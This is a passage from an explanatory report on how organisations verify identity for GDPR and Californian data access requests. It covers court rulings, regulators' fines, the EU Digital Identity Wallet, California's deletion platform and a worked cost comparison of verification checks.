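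The court held that a copy of an identity document can be a reasonable way to check identity, as the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, had said before. But Sanoma was wrong to demand one from everybody at the outset. Some requests concerned data that were not very sensitive, and email would have been enough to identify some of the senders. For someone who only wants to stop receiving advertisements, even a redacted copy is usually too much to ask for. Sanoma made exceptions for people who complained, but the court thought that was too late.

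The court gave several reasons for cancelling the fine:

- Sanoma had taken its duty to identify people seriously and had misjudged the balance.
- The GDPR was new. Sanoma had asked the regulator in February 2019 whether it could keep its policy, and the regulator could have told it then to change.
- Most requests came through online accounts, where there was no breach.
- The regulator had not established how often the copy was actually unnecessary.

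Brinkhof (2023), the law firm that represented DPG, says this was the second time a Dutch court had overturned one of the regulator's privacy fines in full. The regulator had six weeks to appeal to the Council of State. Zwenne's slides from late 2023 still list the fine as zero.

Blanket demands for identity documents remain legally risky after the judgment. The finding of a breach stood, and a controller that adopted the same policy today could not argue that the law was new or that the regulator had said nothing.

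### Abusive identity checks

Researchers had criticised such demands before the fine. In *Security Analysis of Subject Access Request Procedures* (2019), Boniface, Fouad and colleagues examined regulators' advice and the procedures of popular websites and tracking companies. The most common flaw they found was a demand for a copy of a national identity card over an insecure channel. They also list the *abusive identity check* as a danger to people who use their right of access. In such a check, a controller demands more data than it needs to authenticate someone, whether or not it has a bad motive.

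For example, an advertising company that tracks web browsers may know a person only by a random identifier in a cookie, a small file stored in their browser. If the person asks for their data and the company demands an identity card, the card cannot show whose browser it was, but it does give the company a name for a profile that had none. The EDPB's solution is for the person to supply the cookie identifier, which lets the company find the right profile without learning anything new about them. This proves that the person has the identifier, but the proof is weak when several people share a computer.

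Two of the researchers, Lauradoux and Santos (2022), took the criticism to the EDPB when it consulted on its guidelines. In *Feedbacks on Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights*, they wrote that national regulators gave people differing recommendations and themselves requested disproportionate or unnecessary documents to verify requesters. A small company's mistakes are easier to understand if the authorities that enforce proportionality also find it hard to apply.

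The Dutch regulator's later advice is more practical. According to JD Supra's *How do you verify the identity of an individual requesting access*, it suggests a login, a text message to confirm an emailed request, or an email to confirm a telephone request, using the contact details on file. It also suggests asking for facts such as the last three digits of the customer's account number and a date of birth. Asking for these facts is less intrusive than asking for a passport copy, but they are much weaker proof than a confirmation message because other organisations hold them too.

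### Requests and documents made with AI

Many genuine requesters now use AI to draft their letters. Under the ICO's guidance of 11 November 2026, these requests are as valid as any other, even if they cite foreign laws or court cases that do not exist. *AI-Generated Data Subject Access Requests* (Judge-Raza and Parsons, 2026) reports that organisations have seen a meaningful rise in the number and complexity of requests. It notes that a controller may refuse a request or charge for it only on objective evidence, such as a pattern of repeated requests or a clear intention to harass.

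Fraudsters may also use AI to make false identity documents or letters of authority. A controller that suspects a fake should check with the person the data is about. The ICO tells controllers to train the staff who handle requests in verifying identity and authority. It does not ask them to work out whether software made the document, which is sensible because a forged letter written by hand would do the same damage.

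The ICO warns that a chatbot may put false contact details into a genuine request, so an unfamiliar reply address could come from a customer who missed the error or from a thief. The controller should check the address against its records and, if unsure, confirm it with the person using contact details it already held. A controller with no earlier contact details cannot do this, and the ICO's short guidance has no alternative for such a controller beyond the general rules on asking for proof of identity.

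### How representatives prove authority

The GDPR does not regulate how a solicitor, relative or claims company proves authority to act for the data subject, so national law on powers of attorney applies. The EDPB expects the controller to be able to show that the authority existed. In countries with special rules on the trustworthiness of lawyers, the controller may only need to confirm that the lawyer is a member of the bar.

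Someone making a request on a data subject's behalf usually offers a signed letter of authority as evidence. This is weak evidence because anyone can write the letter, and most controllers have no specimen of the data subject's signature to compare it with. Contacting the data subject directly is a much better check, but it does not work for people who cannot answer for themselves, such as young children or adults with advanced dementia. For them, the controller needs a document that somebody else can confirm. In England and Wales, a lasting power of attorney, which lets a person choose someone to make decisions for them, has no effect until a public office has registered it, so a controller can check the register.

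Obstructing a request from a proper representative can lead to a fine. In 2023 a woman who held a lasting power of attorney asked a Yorkshire care home for her father's records, including incident reports and CCTV footage. The home's director blocked, erased or concealed records to prevent their disclosure. The ICO's *Care home director found guilty of ignoring request for personal information* (2025) reports that a court fined him £1,100 and ordered him to pay £5,440 in costs. He gave the ICO no explanation, so the case doesn't establish how far an honest doubt about her authority would have excused a delay.

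Claims companies often send requests for hundreds of clients at once. The ICO requires controllers to treat each request as if the client had sent it, and to disregard the company's requests for other clients. This protects genuine clients from a controller that regards the whole batch as a nuisance. It may also make staff less likely to compare the letters and notice that a forger has reused a signature, although they must still satisfy themselves of each client's identity and the company's authority to act.

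### California's graded rules

California's regulations are more specific than the GDPR. They set the level of proof according to what the person requests, so a business does not have to work out for itself how much proof is proportionate.

| Request | Proof |
|---|---|
| Stop selling or sharing my data, or limit the use of my sensitive data | No verification of identity, only the details needed to carry out the request |
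| Tell me which categories of data you hold | Reasonable certainty, for example two reliable details that match the business's records |
| Give me the specific data | Reasonably high certainty, for example three matching details and a declaration signed under penalty of perjury |
| Delete or correct my data | Either level, depending on the sensitivity of the data and the harm that an unauthorised change could do |
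| Any request to know, delete or correct from someone with a password-protected account | The existing login, which the customer must repeat before the business discloses or changes anything |

The first row makes sense because an impostor who stops a company from selling someone's data does that person little harm. The Amsterdam court used the same reasoning about advertising. If a person cannot meet the standard for a full copy, the regulations require the business to consider whether it can at least tell them the categories of data it holds. European guidance does not explicitly describe such an intermediate answer.

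An agent may need to show the consumer's signed permission, and the business may ask the consumer to confirm that permission directly or to verify their own identity. The business cannot ask the consumer for either if the agent holds a power of attorney under the state's probate law or the request is only to stop the sale of data.

The California Privacy Protection Agency has fined companies that ignored these distinctions. In March 2025 American Honda Motor agreed to pay $632,500. Its web form had required the same eight details, including a full postal address, for every kind of request, although Honda generally needed only two to find a person in its database. The agency counted 119 people who had to give more information than necessary to opt out or limit the use of their data, 20 whose requests Honda denied, and 14 who had to confirm their agent's permission directly. These 153 cases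 accounted for $382,500 of the fine. The rest was for other breaches, including a cookie tool that made it harder to refuse cookies than to accept them.

In May 2025 the clothing retailer Todd Snyder agreed to pay $345,178. It had asked people who made privacy requests for a photograph of themselves holding an identity document, even if they only wanted to opt out. Its opt-out tool had also failed for 40 days. The agency did not accept the company's reliance on an outside supplier's privacy software as an excuse.

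Both decisions mainly concern opt-outs, for which the regulations forbid identity checks. They give businesses much less guidance on how much proof they may request before releasing a full copy of someone's data. California has published no comparable fine for accepting too little proof from an impostor, so the main lesson for a cautious compliance department is probably to ask for less.

### Abuse by the real person

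Much of the recent argument over access requests concerns people who use their real identities. In Brillen Rottler, a man living in Austria subscribed to the newsletter of an optician in Arnsberg, Germany, and requested his data 13 days later. The company refused, arguing that he was known for making such requests to claim damages, and he sought compensation.

On 19 March 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a controller may refuse a request, even a person's first, as abusive if its sole purpose is to claim compensation later for an alleged breach of the GDPR (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24*, 2026). A request can be "excessive" under Article 12(5) because of its nature as well as the number of requests, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Court Defines Limits to the GDPR Right of Access*.

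The ruling is narrow, because the controller must prove the abuse to a high standard. Faegre Drinker's *Court of Justice of the European Union Rules That a First Data* (2026) warns organisations not to use the judgment to deny requests that are merely difficult. MediaLaws' *Can the right of access be abused?* reads it together with two earlier rulings, including one from 2023 in which the CJEU held that a patient was entitled to a free first copy of his dental records even though he wanted it for a possible claim against the dentist. A person may therefore request data to find evidence for a real dispute, but not to create a dispute in order to be paid.

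The judgment also raises the cost of a wrong refusal. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU First Request for Access May Be Rejected as Abusive Under GDPR*, failing to act on a request can itself make a controller liable for damages. People who supplied their data only to manufacture a claim get nothing, because their own conduct caused the loss. A genuine customer refused for lack of a passport has a much stronger claim to damages.

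The EU may add a rule on abuse to the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. Its version of Article 12(5) would have let controllers refuse people who used the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data, and would have made it easier to show that a request was excessive. That wording could have defeated the patient's request in the dental case. The Council, which represents the member states, has its own draft definition of abuse, but the European Parliament had not settled its position by October. Until the two institutions agree on a text, controllers must apply the existing Article 12 as the CJEU interprets it.

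None of this helps much against forged requests, because the man who wrote to the optician used his own name and the dispute was about his motive. A controller that suspects impersonation should ask for proof of identity under Article 12(6), since refusing the request under Article 12(5) would mean accusing the real person of bad faith.

Forged requests can also make their victim look like a serial claimant. If a forger writes to 100 companies in someone's name and the victim later sends a request of their own, a company that knows of the earlier letters may mistake the victim for an abuser. No reported case involves this, but the possibility is another reason to establish who sent the earlier requests before drawing conclusions from their number.

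### Where the burden should fall

Regulators can defend the law's vagueness by arguing that one rule has to serve hospitals, corner shops and advertising networks. The Amsterdam court accepted this argument when DPG claimed that Article 12(2) was too unclear to justify a fine. Regulators have a better argument, which is that the less intrusive check is usually also the more secure one. In the experiments, logins were far more secure than copied identity cards. A controller with up-to-date contact details can therefore usually choose a check that is both proportionate and secure.

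Privacy advocates base their argument on the purpose of the right of access. The Open Rights Group's *ICO consultation on Right of Access Guidance* describes access as a prerequisite for checking whether an organisation is using data legally. A controller that is breaking the law benefits when requesters give up, and it also decides how strict the identity check is. Advocates can add that people who distrust a company enough to ask what data it holds are unlikely to want to send it a passport. But a check that is too light violates the privacy rights of the victim of a forged request.

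The ICO received 15,335 complaints about mishandled access requests in 2023, 45% of all its complaints and 13.5% more than the year before, according to ITPro's *Disgruntled ex-employees are using ‘weaponized’ data subject access requests to pester firms*. Advocates can read this as evidence that organisations routinely fail genuine requesters. Employers can reply that many of the complaints come from former staff who want to press them into a settlement, but neither interpretation concerns impostors.

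Data protection officers have the most objections to the present rules. Their employers are liable both for demanding too much proof of identity and for accepting too little, and the interviews in *From Shield to Sword* show how unsure some officers are about what they may ask for. Sanoma asked its regulator and waited years for an answer. In *The New Guidelines on Data Access Requests*, lawyers at the Irish firm Matheson complained that the EDPB's draft demanded more of controllers, in particular by rejecting any proportionality limit on the effort of answering a request.

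Officers can also defend a strict rule on security grounds, which the Amsterdam court did not consider. The court faulted Sanoma for being too rigid, but attackers in the experiments often succeeded by persuading staff to make an exception. An officer who applies one strict rule to everybody is hard to manipulate, whereas the EDPB's instruction to assess each time what information is needed gives a persuasive forger a chance to argue for a weaker check.

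This is a strong objection to improvised exceptions, but it doesn't justify Sanoma's policy. Sanoma relaxed its demand when people complained, which helps a persistent impostor as much as a persistent customer. A controller can decide in advance which checks it accepts for each kind of data, begin with the least intrusive and refuse any weaker check that isn't on the list. Such a rule would allow different forms of proof without lowering the standard, and it is compatible with the court's reasoning.

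That answer does not work for a data broker that has never dealt with the person, because the broker can use almost none of the checks that the EDPB prefers. It can ask for a document that it cannot authenticate, or accept facts that a stranger could buy from another broker. The EDPB's guidelines sometimes permit asking for a document, but they do not explain how the broker can tell whether it is real.

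## Verification designs that protect both the right and the data

A data broker has to answer a request even if it cannot judge a passport scan, and an online shop has to answer one even if the customer has forgotten their password. Some designs for these cases establish who is asking, and others limit the loss when an impostor gets through. Controllers need both, because several organisations in the experiments had a sound identity check but waived it after hearing an excuse and sent the file to an address they had never used before.

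### Logins and codes

In 2022 Di Martino and colleagues recommended that controllers verify a customer through their online account if they have one, and otherwise by sending a code to a known email address or telephone number. They recommended asking for facts from the customer's record only if neither option is available.

For requests made through an account, the researchers advise requiring at least the same second factor as an ordinary login, meaning a further proof besides the password, such as a code from an app on the customer's phone. Asking for it again when the customer requests the data makes sense, because otherwise anyone who finds the account open on a shared computer can get the file.

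For a small company that has customer accounts but no software for exporting data, the researchers suggest showing a random identifier on each account page for the customer to copy into an email or letter. Twelve random letters and digits allow about 4.7 × 10¹⁸ possibilities, too many to guess. But the identifier proves only that the requester has seen the page, perhaps months ago, so the company should replace it after every request.

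If the customer has no account, the controller can send a code to the email address on file and ask the customer to send it back. Staff should take that address from the record rather than click "reply", because an email can carry a separate reply address that many mail programs hardly show. A forger can put the victim's address in the sender line and their own in the reply field, so a clerk who checks only the sender and clicks "reply" will send the code to the forger.

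Neither method gives the controller new personal data, but a careless message can reveal that the victim is a customer. A dating site does this if it answers a stranger with "we have sent a code to the address on file". Many password-reset pages avoid the problem by showing everyone the same message. A controller could treat data requests the same way and answer only about addresses the requester has proved they control. It would then truthfully tell a forger writing from a look-alike address that it holds nothing under that address. This would prevent much of the enumeration described earlier, at least where the controller files people by email address. A genuine customer who has forgotten which address they used would get an incomplete answer, so the controller should invite requesters to list other addresses and send a code to each.

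Codes work only if the controller had the contact details before the request. Lauradoux points out that a website could make later requests safer by asking for a telephone number at registration, but Recital 64 of the GDPR discourages keeping data solely to authenticate requests. A shop that already needs the number for deliveries avoids this conflict, while a newsletter with only an email address does not.

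### Facts that one organisation shares with the customer

Questions about the customer's record suit people who have no account and no working email address. The questions should ask for facts specific to the organisation. Di Martino and colleagues consider serial numbers relatively safe if the controller asks for several, but they also warn that such questions can be a burden. Many honest customers cannot name the date of their last purchase or find the serial number of an appliance.

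A verification question can itself disclose personal data. Asking "How much was your last loan repayment?" reveals to an impostor that the victim has a loan. A form that asks every requester the same questions avoids this.

A controller also has to limit the number of guesses. Someone who gets three attempts at a five-digit PIN has a 0.003% chance of guessing it, but unlimited attempts guarantee success. The automobile association that emailed a file locked with a date of birth allowed unlimited attempts. *From Shield to Sword* warns that even a strong password does not fully solve this, because the recipient can keep the file and attack it later with better tools. A download page that locks after a few wrong codes and expires after a few days is safer than an encrypted attachment.

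### The EU Digital Identity Wallet

The EU Digital Identity Wallet is a planned phone app that holds identity data issued under the authority of a member state. It could replace the passport scan with something a controller can check. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2982* (2024) sets out much of the technical process:

1. An official provider checks the person's identity to the EU's highest assurance level. It then issues identity data tied to a secret cryptographic key that the wallet controls.
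2. An organisation that wants to accept the wallet registers and declares which data it will ask for. It gets a certificate that identifies it.
3. When the organisation asks for data, the wallet checks the certificate and shows the user who is asking and for what.
4. The user approves the request and can disclose some items without the rest, for example a name and date of birth but no address.
5. The wallet proves that it holds the secret key, and the organisation checks the issuer's digital signature.

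A stolen or generated image of an identity card is useless here. A cloned face does not help an impostor use an existing wallet, but it might deceive the provider at enrolment if the liveness and injection defences fail. The impostor would then hold a genuine wallet in the victim's name, and every organisation that accepts wallets would trust it. Controllers that rely on wallets therefore depend heavily on how carefully 27 countries enrol people.

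The wallet proves who the requester is, but the controller still has to find the right record. A shop may know only a customer's name, email address and delivery address, while the compulsory identity data in a wallet covers name, date and place of birth, and nationality. If the shop compares only names, anyone with the same name and a genuine wallet can pass. Comparing dates of birth as well can still leave people with common names indistinguishable. If 10,000 people share a name and their dates of birth are spread evenly over 60 years, or about 21,900 days, each has a 37% chance of sharing a date of birth with at least one of the others.

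Organisations may not ask a wallet for data beyond what they registered. The European Commission's *Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1731 de la Comisión* (2026), which amended the technical rules in July, requires a wallet to warn the user and get explicit confirmation before sharing their portrait. The organisation may keep the portrait only if it needs it to identify or authenticate the person, or if the law requires it. Until 11 August 2028, wallets do not have to check the certificates that list what each organisation registered, so users will have less help spotting excessive requests.

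The wallet should also stop organisations from linking a user's transactions, but this protection covers uses that do not require identification, such as proving one's age, whereas people requesting their own data have to identify themselves. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports that digital rights groups have warned that the safeguards are not ready and that the system could make people easier to track.

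### The wallet's erasure function

The technical rules require the wallet to let users choose an organisation they have dealt with through it, ask that organisation to erase the data the wallet supplied, and see their earlier requests. The rules include no similar function for access requests, although an organisation could use the ordinary identity check when it receives one.

In Italy's technical documentation, *User's Attributes Deletion*, the wallet uses its transaction log to list the organisations that have received data identifying the user. The user picks one, and the wallet records the request and opens that organisation's erasure page in the browser. The organisation authenticates the user, deletes the data and sends the result to the wallet.

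The organisation chooses how to authenticate the user on that page. The documentation suggests an electronic identity card or the wallet itself, but allows any method with an appropriate level of assurance. If an organisation chose a weak method, a forger who found the page could request an erasure without the victim's wallet. In its *Response to ARF Discussion topics*, a comment on the wallet's design, the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) warned that weak mechanisms could lead to unauthorised erasure or create new ways to track users. It also asked how people would enforce erasure against an organisation in another member state.

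The AEPD also stressed that the function covers only data presented through the wallet. A social network that used the wallet once to check someone's age would not have to delete their photographs. This limits the damage a forged request can do, but a person who wants everything deleted has to make a separate request. The Italian text may go further, since one step calls for the organisation to delete all the attributes it holds that are tied to the user.

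The transaction log helps the owner remember which organisations have their data, but anyone who can unlock the wallet can read it too. A suspicious partner could learn which companies the victim uses without writing to 99 of them.

### The rollout in December 2026

Every EU member state must offer a wallet by 24 December 2026. Europe's cybersecurity agency wrote early in the year that no wallet had been deployed or certified, according to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reports that only three countries had delivered one by mid-September.

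On 2 December a senior official in Latvia's digital ministry said it was already clear that practically no country would meet the deadline. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reports that the European Commission was still developing the certification requirements and that Latvia was still working on regulations and procurement. The official's view may differ from the count of three because a country can release an app before anyone certifies it.

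Controllers will still need other identity checks after the wallet is fully rolled out. *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a guide from Estonia's information system authority (RIA), explains that using the wallet is voluntary and that people can keep using other forms of electronic identity. Only certain services that require electronic identification will have to accept the wallet, so most shops and data brokers will probably be free to refuse it.

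### A limited number of request tokens

*From Shield to Sword* proposes a clearinghouse that would limit how many organisations a forger could write to. A person would log in to a central service with a government-issued credential, receive a small number of one-time tokens and attach one to each access request. The organisation would redeem the token on receipt.

Suppose the limit is 20 tokens a month and each forged request has a 1% chance of producing a leak. A month's 20 requests would have an 18% chance of producing at least one leak, compared with 63% for 100 requests. At that rate, the 99 letters about Victim C in the first round would have taken five months to send.

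The proposal does not specify whether a token would name its holder, which matters more than the limit. If tokens are anonymous, an attacker can get 20 with their own genuine credential and attach them to letters in the victim's name, and an accomplice can get 20 more. If each token names the person who obtained it, the organisation can reject any letter in another name, so the limit would matter only against someone who had obtained the victim's credential.

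Named tokens also reveal more. If an organisation redeems one with the clearinghouse, the clearinghouse learns that a particular person has written to a clinic, a trade union or a dating site. The researchers themselves warn of new privacy concerns and a valuable target for criminals. Cryptography can let an issuer create tokens it cannot recognise later, but combining this technique with a verified name is more complicated.

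The limit would also slow genuine users. Someone who wants to write to 500 data brokers would need 25 months. The GDPR sets no fixed limit on how many controllers a person may ask, so the EU would probably have to change the law first.

### Known addresses, notices and delays

If an identity check lets a forged request through, the controller can still protect the data by sending it only to contact details it held before the request. This worked even for organisations that believed the forgery. The controller also needs a rule for failed deliveries, because the insurer in *From Shield to Sword* emailed Victim B's file to the attackers after its letter came back. Staff should treat a returned letter as a failed check and start again with a different check. Di Martino and colleagues also advise making sure that the postal address is up to date, since a new occupant may open the envelope instead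 of returning it.

A notice tells the data subject that someone has asked for their data and explains how to stop the release. The controller should send it to every contact it holds, because the attacker may control one of them. If each notice has an independent 50% chance of reaching the victim in time, the chance that at least one does is 75% with two notices and about 88% with three. The notice should contain no personal data and no login link, because login links would train customers to trust phishing emails.

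Notice and delay are of little use without each other. The social media platform that released its archive after about 19 minutes left almost no time to object, and a delay doesn't help if nobody knows there is anything to object to. The GDPR forbids undue delay and normally allows one month, so a hold of about a week for sensitive files seems defensible. The waiting periods for erasure described earlier work in the same way, except that the controller can suspend the record at once.

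### Data that a business never sends

California limits the loss by keeping some data out of the reply. Under its regulations, a business that answers a request for specific data must not disclose:

- Social Security, driving licence or other government identification numbers
- financial account numbers
- health insurance or medical identification numbers
- account passwords, or security questions and answers
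- unique biometric data generated from measurements of the body, such as a fingerprint scan.

The business must still tell the person that it holds data of that type. For example, it would say that it has a fingerprint scan but would not send the scan.

The rule would have barred two of the worst disclosures to Pavur and Knerr, the Social Security number and the leaked passwords. In *From Shield to Sword*, it would have blocked the release of the bank account, identity card and driving licence numbers. But it would not have covered home addresses, dates of birth or telephone numbers, which the attackers relied on to get other organisations to find the right record. So the rule does more to prevent fraud with the stolen data than to prevent chaining.

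A genuine customer usually knows their own bank account number, so they lose little except the chance to notice a wrong digit in the record.

European controllers have less room to do this. The GDPR has no such list, and the CJEU held in 2023 that a copy must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction of the person's data. Withholding identification numbers from everybody could therefore breach the right of access. It would be safer to send most of the file after an ordinary check and release the numbers only after a stricter one. This approach fits the principle of proportionality, although no court seems to have tested it.

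### Automated handling

Google and Facebook let users download their data through a page behind the login. Lauradoux compares this with requests handled manually by a data protection officer. The automated page is secure if the user's password is secret, unique and hard to guess, while manual handling is secure if the officer chooses a good check and knows how to carry it out. All the published impersonation attacks in the comparison succeeded against manual handling.

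Automation removes the employee whom a forger could persuade, but it makes a stolen password more useful to a thief. An intruder can use an export tool to get everything in one file instead of clicking through page after page of an account, where some data may not appear at all. The intruders at Spotify, Twitter and 23andMe all used such tools. A clerk who normally sees one request a week would also ask questions about 500 in a day, while software will answer them all unless someone has set an alarm.

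An export tool needs protections that the rest of the account may not have, such as a second factor at the time of the request, a notice to every contact method on file, and a delay before the download. The company should also count downloads across all accounts and pause them if the number jumps.

People who cannot log in will still need help from staff, so a forger could still persuade an employee to help them. The company can limit what a deceived employee can do by using software that lets support staff start a new identity check but not release a file or change where it goes. A forger who persuades an employee over the phone would then still have to pass the check.

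### California's deletion platform

California has taken identity checks for one type of request away from data brokers altogether. The state's privacy agency runs the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which opened to residents in January 2026. It works as follows:

1. The person proves that they live in California, either through the state's identity service or through Login.gov, the federal government's sign-in service.
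2. They enter details that brokers may hold on them, such as names, date of birth, postcode, email addresses, telephone numbers and advertising identifiers from their devices.
3. The platform turns these details into *hashes*, which are codes of fixed length calculated from the data. The same telephone number always gives the same hash, but nobody can run the calculation backwards.
4. Since 1 August 2026, every registered broker has had to collect the lists of hashes at least once every 45 days. The broker hashes its own records in the same way, looks for matches and deletes the data, apart from certain exempt types.

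The person proves their residence once, and no broker has to ask a stranger for a passport it cannot check.

Proof of residence establishes less than proof of identity, though. The platform can confirm an email address or telephone number by sending a code, but it is much harder to confirm that a former postcode or advertising identifier belongs to the person who typed it. California therefore limits the effect of a doubtful match. If a broker links one identifier to several people, it must stop selling their data instead of deleting it. A broker must also stop selling a person's data if it rejects their deletion request because it cannot verify the request.

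Errors do little harm here because the platform sends no files back, so a forger who gets through can make brokers delete a marketing profile but cannot read it. The rules forbid brokers from using the lists for other purposes, but a dishonest broker could still work out which telephone numbers are on the list, because there are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers to hash.

The same design would be dangerous for access requests. If a central page collected copies of a person's data from hundreds of brokers, an intruder with one stolen login could get what would otherwise take a long chain of forged requests.

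### Four hard cases

The table applies each design to four people whom ordinary checks serve badly. The entries are inferences from how the designs work, because nobody has tested most of the designs against such attackers.

| Design | Ex-partner who knows everything | Data broker with no prior contact | Person locked out of their email | Dissident whose state forges papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
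| Login with second factor | Holds unless the ex-partner has the password and the phone | Unavailable | Works if they can still log in | Holds if the state cannot intercept the second factor |
| Code to the email on file | Holds unless the mailbox is shared | Weak, because the broker bought the address | Unusable | Holds if the mailbox is out of the state's reach |
| Organisation-specific facts | Fails | Mostly unavailable | Works | May fail if the state can obtain bills or bank records |
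| EU wallet | Holds unless the ex-partner can unlock it | Proves the name, but may not find the right record | Works | Depends on which state issued it |
| Named request tokens | Same as the credential behind them | Work as proof of name | Work | Fail if the hostile state issues the credential |
| Reply only to known contacts | Fails if the ex-partner still lives at the address | Weak, because contacts may be wrong | Needs a second contact | Holds if the contacts are safe |
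| Notice and delay | Holds if the victim sees the notice | Often impossible | Protects the real owner of the mailbox | Holds if the victim sees the notice |
| Withholding identification numbers | Little help | Reduces fraud | No effect | Little help |
| California's platform | Prevents theft, but not a forged deletion | Works for deletion only | Works with other details | Prevents theft, but only for residents |

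Identity questions about the victim's past don't stop an ex-partner who shared it. Protection depends on which devices, mailboxes and addresses the ex-partner can still use. A letter to the address on file may be the worst choice if the victim has moved out and the ex-partner has stayed. Telephone call-backs have the same weakness when the two still share a home.

As with erasure, a notice to a shared mailbox could endanger a genuine requester who is leaving an abusive partner. A controller could let customers mark contacts as private in advance and send notices only to those contacts. It should not let them do this in the request itself, because a forger would use the option to block the warning.

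A data broker may hold several addresses for a person, but it bought them and some will be wrong. If it posts a code to one that the requester did not supply, a correct reply shows that the requester can receive mail there. That is better evidence than a passport scan, though it does not rule out other people in the household. A digital identity wallet would prove the requester's name and date of birth, but it would also give verified identity data to a company that trades in personal data. The wallet does not help if the broker's record has only an advertising identifier.

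The Californian model avoids most of these problems for deletion requests. Access requests are harder, and until digital identity wallets are common, a European broker has no check that is strong, cheap and open to everyone. A broker that is unsure who is making a request could at least describe the categories and sources of its data while it waits for better proof.

Someone locked out of their old mailbox makes the same claim as the forgers in the Belgian retest, and staff cannot tell them apart by reading the letter. Sending a warning to the old mailbox and waiting for a reply can help staff distinguish them. If the claim is false, the real owner may read the warning and object, whereas a warning about a true claim will go unread. A week's silence proves little on its own, because the real owner may be on holiday, but a controller can combine it with another check, such as a wallet or a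 code sent by post.

A state that wants a dissident's data can pass any identity check that relies on documents it issues itself, such as passports. Lauradoux notes that public electronic identification could authenticate requests from EU residents, but that controllers would need another method for people outside the EU. A dissident living in Germany could therefore get a German digital identity wallet, but one still in the home country could not. A text message to a phone number in the home country is also a poor second factor, because the state can probably make the operator redirect it.

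A German wallet does not protect a user if the controller also accepts a passport from anyone without a wallet, since a forger will send a passport instead. Online services could let users at high risk switch off weaker checks in advance, so that only the login and a chosen second factor can release their data. These users would have to accept that they might permanently lose access if they lost both.

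### An illustrative calculation

In this invented example, a controller receives 1,000 requests in a year, 10 of them forged. Check A lets through 50% of forgeries and wrongly rejects 5% of genuine requesters. Check B lets through 5% of forgeries but wrongly rejects 20% of genuine requesters.

On average, the controller leaks five files and refuses 49.5 of the 990 genuine requesters with check A. With check B, it leaks 0.5 files and refuses 198. Check B therefore prevents 4.5 leaks and adds about 149 wrongful refusals, or 33 for each leak prevented. It is the better choice only if one leak does more harm than 33 wrongful refusals.

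In general, the break-even number of refusals per leak is

(r_B − r_A)(1 − f) / ((a_A − a_B) f),

where r is the false rejection rate of each check, a is its false acceptance rate, and f is the share of requests that are forged. With one forged request in 1,000, the result is 333 instead of 33. The two checks are exactly as good as before, but there are fewer leaks to prevent. Since nobody knows how common forged requests are, a controller can't calculate its own break-even number with any confidence. It can still compare types of data. For a file of medical records, one leak could well be worse than 33 refusals, but for a list of newsletter subscriptions it almost certainly isn't.

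Now suppose the controller also sends notices and waits a week, and that 60% of victims object in time. Other measures change the result too:

| Design | Files leaked | Genuine people refused |
|---|---|---|
| Check A | 5 | 49.5 |
| Check B | 0.5 | 198 |
| Check A with notice and delay | 2 | 49.5 |
| Check B with notice and delay | 0.2 | 198 |
| Check B with a strong fallback | 1.45 | 99 |
| Check B with a weak fallback | 5.25 | 99 |

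Notice and delay reduce the leaks from check A by three without refusing anyone else, although about 940 genuine requesters each wait an extra week. Notice and delay also weaken the case for the stricter check. With them in place for both checks, B prevents only 1.8 more leaks than A, and the break-even number rises from 33 to about 83, or from 333 to about 833 with a single forgery. The 60% may be too optimistic for the forgeries that matter most, because an ex-partner who can pass the check may also be able to delete the warning.

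Withholding identification numbers makes each leak less harmful, which can change which check is better. When 10 requests are forged, a controller that thinks a leak is as bad as 40 refusals should prefer check B. If leaving out the numbers halves that harm, a leak is only as bad as 20 refusals and check A is better.

In the last two rows of the table, people whom check B rejects can prove their identity another way. If this fallback accepts half of the genuine people who use it and 10% of the forgers, the controller leaks 1.45 files and refuses 99 genuine people. Compared with check A, it prevents 3.55 leaks for 49.5 more refusals, so the break-even number falls to about 14. But if the fallback accepts half of the forgers, as a persuadable employee might, the controller leaks 5.25 files, which is more than with check A, and still refuses twice as many genuine people.
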